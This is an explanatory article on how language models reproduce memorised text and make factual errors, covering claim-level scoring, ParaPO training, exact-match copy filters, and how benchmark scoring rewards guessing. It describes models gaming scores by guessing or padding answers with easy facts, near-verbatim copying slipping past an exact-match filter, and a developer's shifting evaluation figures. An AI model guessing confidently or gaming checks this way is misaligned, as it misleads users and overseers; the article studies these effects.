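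The score depends on how the answer is divided into claims. GPT-4o's dissertation answer scores one out of three if the claims are the title, university and year. It scores three out of five if the statements that Kalai has a doctorate and wrote a dissertation also count. The user asked only for the title, but it counts no more than the other claims. A model could also raise its score by adding easy facts to an answer.

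Scoring by answer counts a response as correct only if every detail in it is right. This suits a user who needs an error-free reference, but it gives GPT-4o's answer the same score as Llama's, which had no correct details. It also penalises longer answers, because they contain more details that could be wrong.

Which model looks better can depend on whether a test counts correct fields or fully correct references. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, GPT-5 got slightly more fields right than Claude (81.4% against 80.4%), but fewer of its references were fully correct (46.1% against 53.0%). The second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Scores also depend on how a correct field is defined. About 91% of author fields were right when only the first author's surname had to match, and about 80% when every surname did.

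Neither method considers how much harm an error does. In medical advice, a tenfold error in a dose matters far more than a wrong publication date. Scoring by severity gives each claim a weight:

score = total weight of the correct claims / total weight of all claims

How much weight an error should get depends on what the user needs. A reference with the correct title and first author but the wrong year is good enough for finding the paper, but not for copying into a bibliography. Kalai and colleagues say that penalties would ideally reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question, the application and the users. Two researchers could agree on which claims in an answer are true and still give it very different severity scores.

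## How post-training shifts the balance

Post-training starts from the pre-trained weights and makes some continuations more probable and others less. Training on example answers uses the same penalty as pre-training, so the tokens of those answers become more probable. Training on preferences makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes every token of a high-scoring answer more probable.

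### Training against copying

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, used preference training to make models copy less. For each model, they followed these steps:

1. Give the model the first 64 tokens of documents from a sample of a million web pages, and compare the next 32 tokens it writes with the real ones.
2. Keep the 16,000 passages that it reproduces most closely.
3. Have a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrase each passage.
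4. Train the first model to prefer the paraphrase to the original.

The penalty for each pair is:

penalty = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(paraphrase) / p₀(paraphrase)) − ln(p(original) / p₀(original))])

Here p is the probability the model gives a passage now, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ again gives a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. At the start both ratios are 1, so the penalty is 0.69. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.31 once the paraphrase is 148 times as probable as before and the original 148 times less probable. If the original had a 50% chance of appearing, its chance would drop to about 0.3%. Because token probabilities multiply, a fall of about 5% in the probability of each of the passage's 96 tokens is enough to cause this drop.

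The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a completion model. A test passage counts as copied if more than half of it appears in the output in the same order. The last column shows the share of public-domain books and poems that the model could quote when asked for them by title.

| Extra training | Web passages copied | Book passages copied | 11-gram overlap in creative writing | Famous texts quoted |
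|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 15.6% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| Unlearning the tested books | 28.3% | 0.0% | 17.7% | 17.0% |
| Paraphrases alone | 31.9% | 11.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| ParaPO with random passages | 24.4% | 12.6% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| ParaPO with memorised passages | 21.6% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% |

Unlearning, which lowers the probability of a chosen set of texts, stopped the model from copying those books but had little effect on its copying of other text. Training on the paraphrases alone also had little effect, so the comparison with the original seems to matter. ParaPO reduced copying of every kind, but it nearly eliminated quotations that a user had asked for. The model also lost about three to five points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.

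The effect extended beyond the 16,000 training passages. Among 10,000 other documents, many of those the model had predicted best became less probable, while most of the rest hardly changed.

After post-training, only the long matches became rarer. For Tulu 3 8B SFT, an assistant built from Llama 3.1 8B, Chen and colleagues write that 11-gram overlap fell from 16.8% to 12.3%, although their separate results for stories, poems and speeches show a larger fall, to an average of about 7.4%. The 5-gram overlap stayed between 97% and 98%. They suggest that the model starts to follow a memorised passage and then diverges from it. That may be right, but the 5-gram figure had little room to fall, because nearly every five-word phrase in fluent writing occurs somewhere in a large corpus.

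### What an exact-match filter lets through

A filter can block copying while the model writes. Suppose it forbids any word that would complete a four-word run from a protected book. If a user types the start of the Dursley sentence, up to "were proud to say", the filter checks only the words the model adds.

The model writes "that they were". The filter blocks "perfectly", so the model uses its next choice, "completely", and the count starts again. After "normal, thank you", the filter blocks "very" and the model writes "so much". The result, "that they were completely normal, thank you so much", differs from Rowling's text by only two words.

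Blocking only longer runs lets even closer copies through. If the limit is ten tokens, a 50-token passage can pass with just five substitutions and still count as near-verbatim by the usual standard of five edits.

A blocked token can also end the recitation, as "politician" did in the entry on the Pakistani hockey player. This seems to have happened often in the CopyBench experiment, where blocking exact matches also stopped most near-exact copying. The outcome depends on how much the later tokens rely on the blocked one. A lightly edited copy can still be a legal problem because, as Lemley and Cooper point out, copyright infringement doesn't require identical text.

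### Hidden or removed

Ordinary post-training can reduce copying even when nobody designs it to. Chen and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with Tulu 3 8B, an assistant that other researchers trained from it using examples, preferences and rewards. Copying of book passages fell from 16.0% to 1.2%, and 11-gram overlap in creative writing fell from 17.3% to 8.7%. But the assistant still quoted famous texts on request about as often as before (28.0% against 26.5%). The model had probably retained the text but become less likely to continue a passage it was given.

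A second version of ParaPO shows this more directly. The researchers added either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" to the system prompt during training, and reversed the preferred answer when the prompt allowed copying. They also mixed in general preference data to protect the model's other abilities. The trained model quoted 27.5% of the famous texts with "Yes" and 10.5% with "No". Its weights were the same both times, so they still held much of the text it didn't quote with "No".

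Telling the model not to copy worked much better after this training. In the original Tulu 3, the instruction reduced overlap in creative writing only from 8.7% to 8.4%, compared with 6.3% for the trained model. However, the trained model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 32.8 to 23.9 when it was told not to copy. All the models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and the method doesn't target retellings that reuse a book's plot or characters.

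Lemley and Cooper note that researchers have recovered memorised books from deployed commercial models. A model that doesn't copy a text in normal use may therefore still have memorised it.

The difference between hiding and removing text matters in law. If a model's weights legally count as a copy of a book, creating or downloading the model could infringe copyright even if nobody extracts the book's text, although a defence such as fair use might still apply. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics. A British court found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did not contain copies of the images used to train it.

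US courts haven't yet decided whether a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find a copy only where extracting the work is straightforward. If so, post-training that makes extraction difficult could protect a developer even if it leaves the text in the weights.

### When guessing pays

Post-training can teach a model to decline when it lacks an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common scoring rules teach it to guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A model that guesses someone's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that answers "I don't know" always gets zero.

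Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first declines to answer the other 40, and the second guesses and gets four right. With one point for each correct answer, the second model wins by 64 to 60, although it has given 36 false answers. If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, the second model loses by 28 to 60.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it would give a fair answer containing invented content. Developers want high scores on these benchmarks, so they have a reason to favour training that makes models guess.

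As a remedy, they propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence target, t. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table works it out for several targets. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75% target as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

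| Chance of being right | No penalty | Target 50%, penalty 1 | Target 75%, penalty 3 | Target 90%, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

"I don't know" always scores zero, so a model should decline to answer whenever the expected score of a guess is negative. Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers in a similar way. Kalai and colleagues want to add these penalties to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing.

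The argument explains why developers might train models to guess, but it doesn't show how much invention the scoring causes. There is some evidence from GPT-4 that post-training can distort confidence. Before post-training, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning. But post-training can also reduce errors, especially common misconceptions that the model copied from its training text.

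Later work supports parts of the remedy. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model with only 4 billion parameters can judge its own confidence about as well as frontier models. On one mathematics test, the small model Qwen3-4B got about 40% right and GPT-5 about 70%, so recognising a doubtful answer seems partly separate from finding the right one. Recognising doubtful answers may be harder to learn for birthdays, which a model can't check by calculation.

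*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues against training with one fixed penalty for wrong answers, because users differ in how much risk they accept. Someone trying to remember a film title may welcome a guess with a 50% chance of being right, but a nurse checking a dose wouldn't. Stating a confidence target in the prompt, meaning how sure the model must be before it answers, should solve this. However, an earlier method that tried it reportedly failed to teach models to behave differently for different targets. The paper proposes a new training method to teach them this.

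A penalty is also less useful when the model has no sign that its answer is doubtful, as may happen when it gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring doesn't account for hedged answers such as "sometime in autumn" and treats small and large errors alike. Even with web search, ordinary scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

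### False statements in rewarded reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a model's memory of its own mistakes. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reward often depends only on the final answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives an example in which a model claims in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona and 3,000 metres tall, retracts this, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". Because the answer is right, training makes the whole attempt more probable, including the false statements.

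They tested this with six open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. One set of questions covered general trivia. The other covered articles and short books that the researchers had first added to the models through further pre-training. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, picked out false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers, and turned each into a multiple-choice question. One option was the false statement, and the other three were plausible alternatives. The researchers then measured:

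change in recall = average recall at later checkpoints − recall at the last checkpoint before training on the statement

"Recall" here means choosing the false statement. As a control, they used false statements the models had made about questions they never trained on.

| Questions | Change for false statements in rewarded reasoning | Change for controls |
|---|---|---|
| Articles and short books | +5.66 points | +0.47 points |
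| General trivia | +4.01 points | −0.13 points |
| Average | +4.83 points | +0.17 points |

Retracting a false statement made almost no difference to its score. In the trivia experiment, the only one with enough retractions to compare, retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. This makes sense because the reward applies to the whole attempt and doesn't single out the retracted part.

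The effect was generally stronger for difficult questions. The training method compares several attempts at the same question and weights each one as follows:

weight = (score of the attempt − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets a weight of about 2.65. If seven are correct, each gets about 0.38. Training therefore reinforces a false statement about seven times as strongly when it appears in the only correct attempt as when it appears in one of seven correct attempts.

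The models also became less likely to reject the false statements. When the researchers replaced one of the other options with "None of the above", which was the correct choice, the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after training on the statement. The false memories lasted through a second round of training. A common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point reduced the effect by only 0.52 points.

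These numbers don't measure how often a model will invent something in ordinary use. Choosing a statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, and random guessing would pick it 25% of the time. The original four options also don't seem to have included the truth, so a higher score may mean only that the model became more likely to pick one falsehood over the others. Atmakuru and Goyal therefore also measured the probability of each false statement given only the original question. That probability rose sharply after the training update and stayed higher, with no comparable rise for the controls.

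Another limitation is that the controls came from questions the models hadn't trained on, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of rewarding a statement from the effect of training on its subject. But the effect was stronger on difficult questions, where the rewards carry more weight, which suggests that the reward matters.

False statements in a model's reasoning are hard to prevent without harming the reasoning. False starts help a model solve mathematics problems, and penalising each one might discourage it from exploring. Checking every statement would also take a lot of resources. GPT-4.1-mini classified 27% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning as containing a false statement.

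### Error rates in late 2026

Recent models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), an independent test launched in October, consists of difficult factual questions. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Its hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals.

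The table compares two leading models. Some of the figures come from Artificial Analysis, and the others follow from its definitions.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | About 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | About 5% | About 22% |
| Declined or partly correct | About 37% | About 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | About 69% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
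| Score with a penalty of 3 | About 45 | About 2 |

Two current commercial models show the effect that Kalai and colleagues describe. Claude answers more questions correctly than the other model, but it also guesses much more often when it doesn't have the answer. It scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, and lower once the penalty is more than about half a point each.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer too often. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score wasn't among the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 1%, in a model with about a billion parameters.

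Models have improved quickly on this kind of test. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models had net scores barely above zero. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 44 on the older version of the test.

But newer models don't always decline to answer more often. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, which left its net score slightly lower. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

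Companies' own figures can be hard to interpret. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours it changed them to 2% and 9.4%, and later restored the original numbers. OpenAI said results vary by a few percentage points with the test conditions. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the company hadn't disclosed how many questions the test contained. None of these rates, including the independent ones, measures how often models make errors in everyday conversations.

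Developers disclose even less about training. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions "diverse datasets", filtering and reinforcement learning, but doesn't list the sources or explain how training scores a wrong answer compared with "I don't know". *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore can't tell why Gemini 4 Carbon declines to answer more often than Claude Fable 5.1. Google may have penalised wrong answers more heavily, used different training data or done something else.
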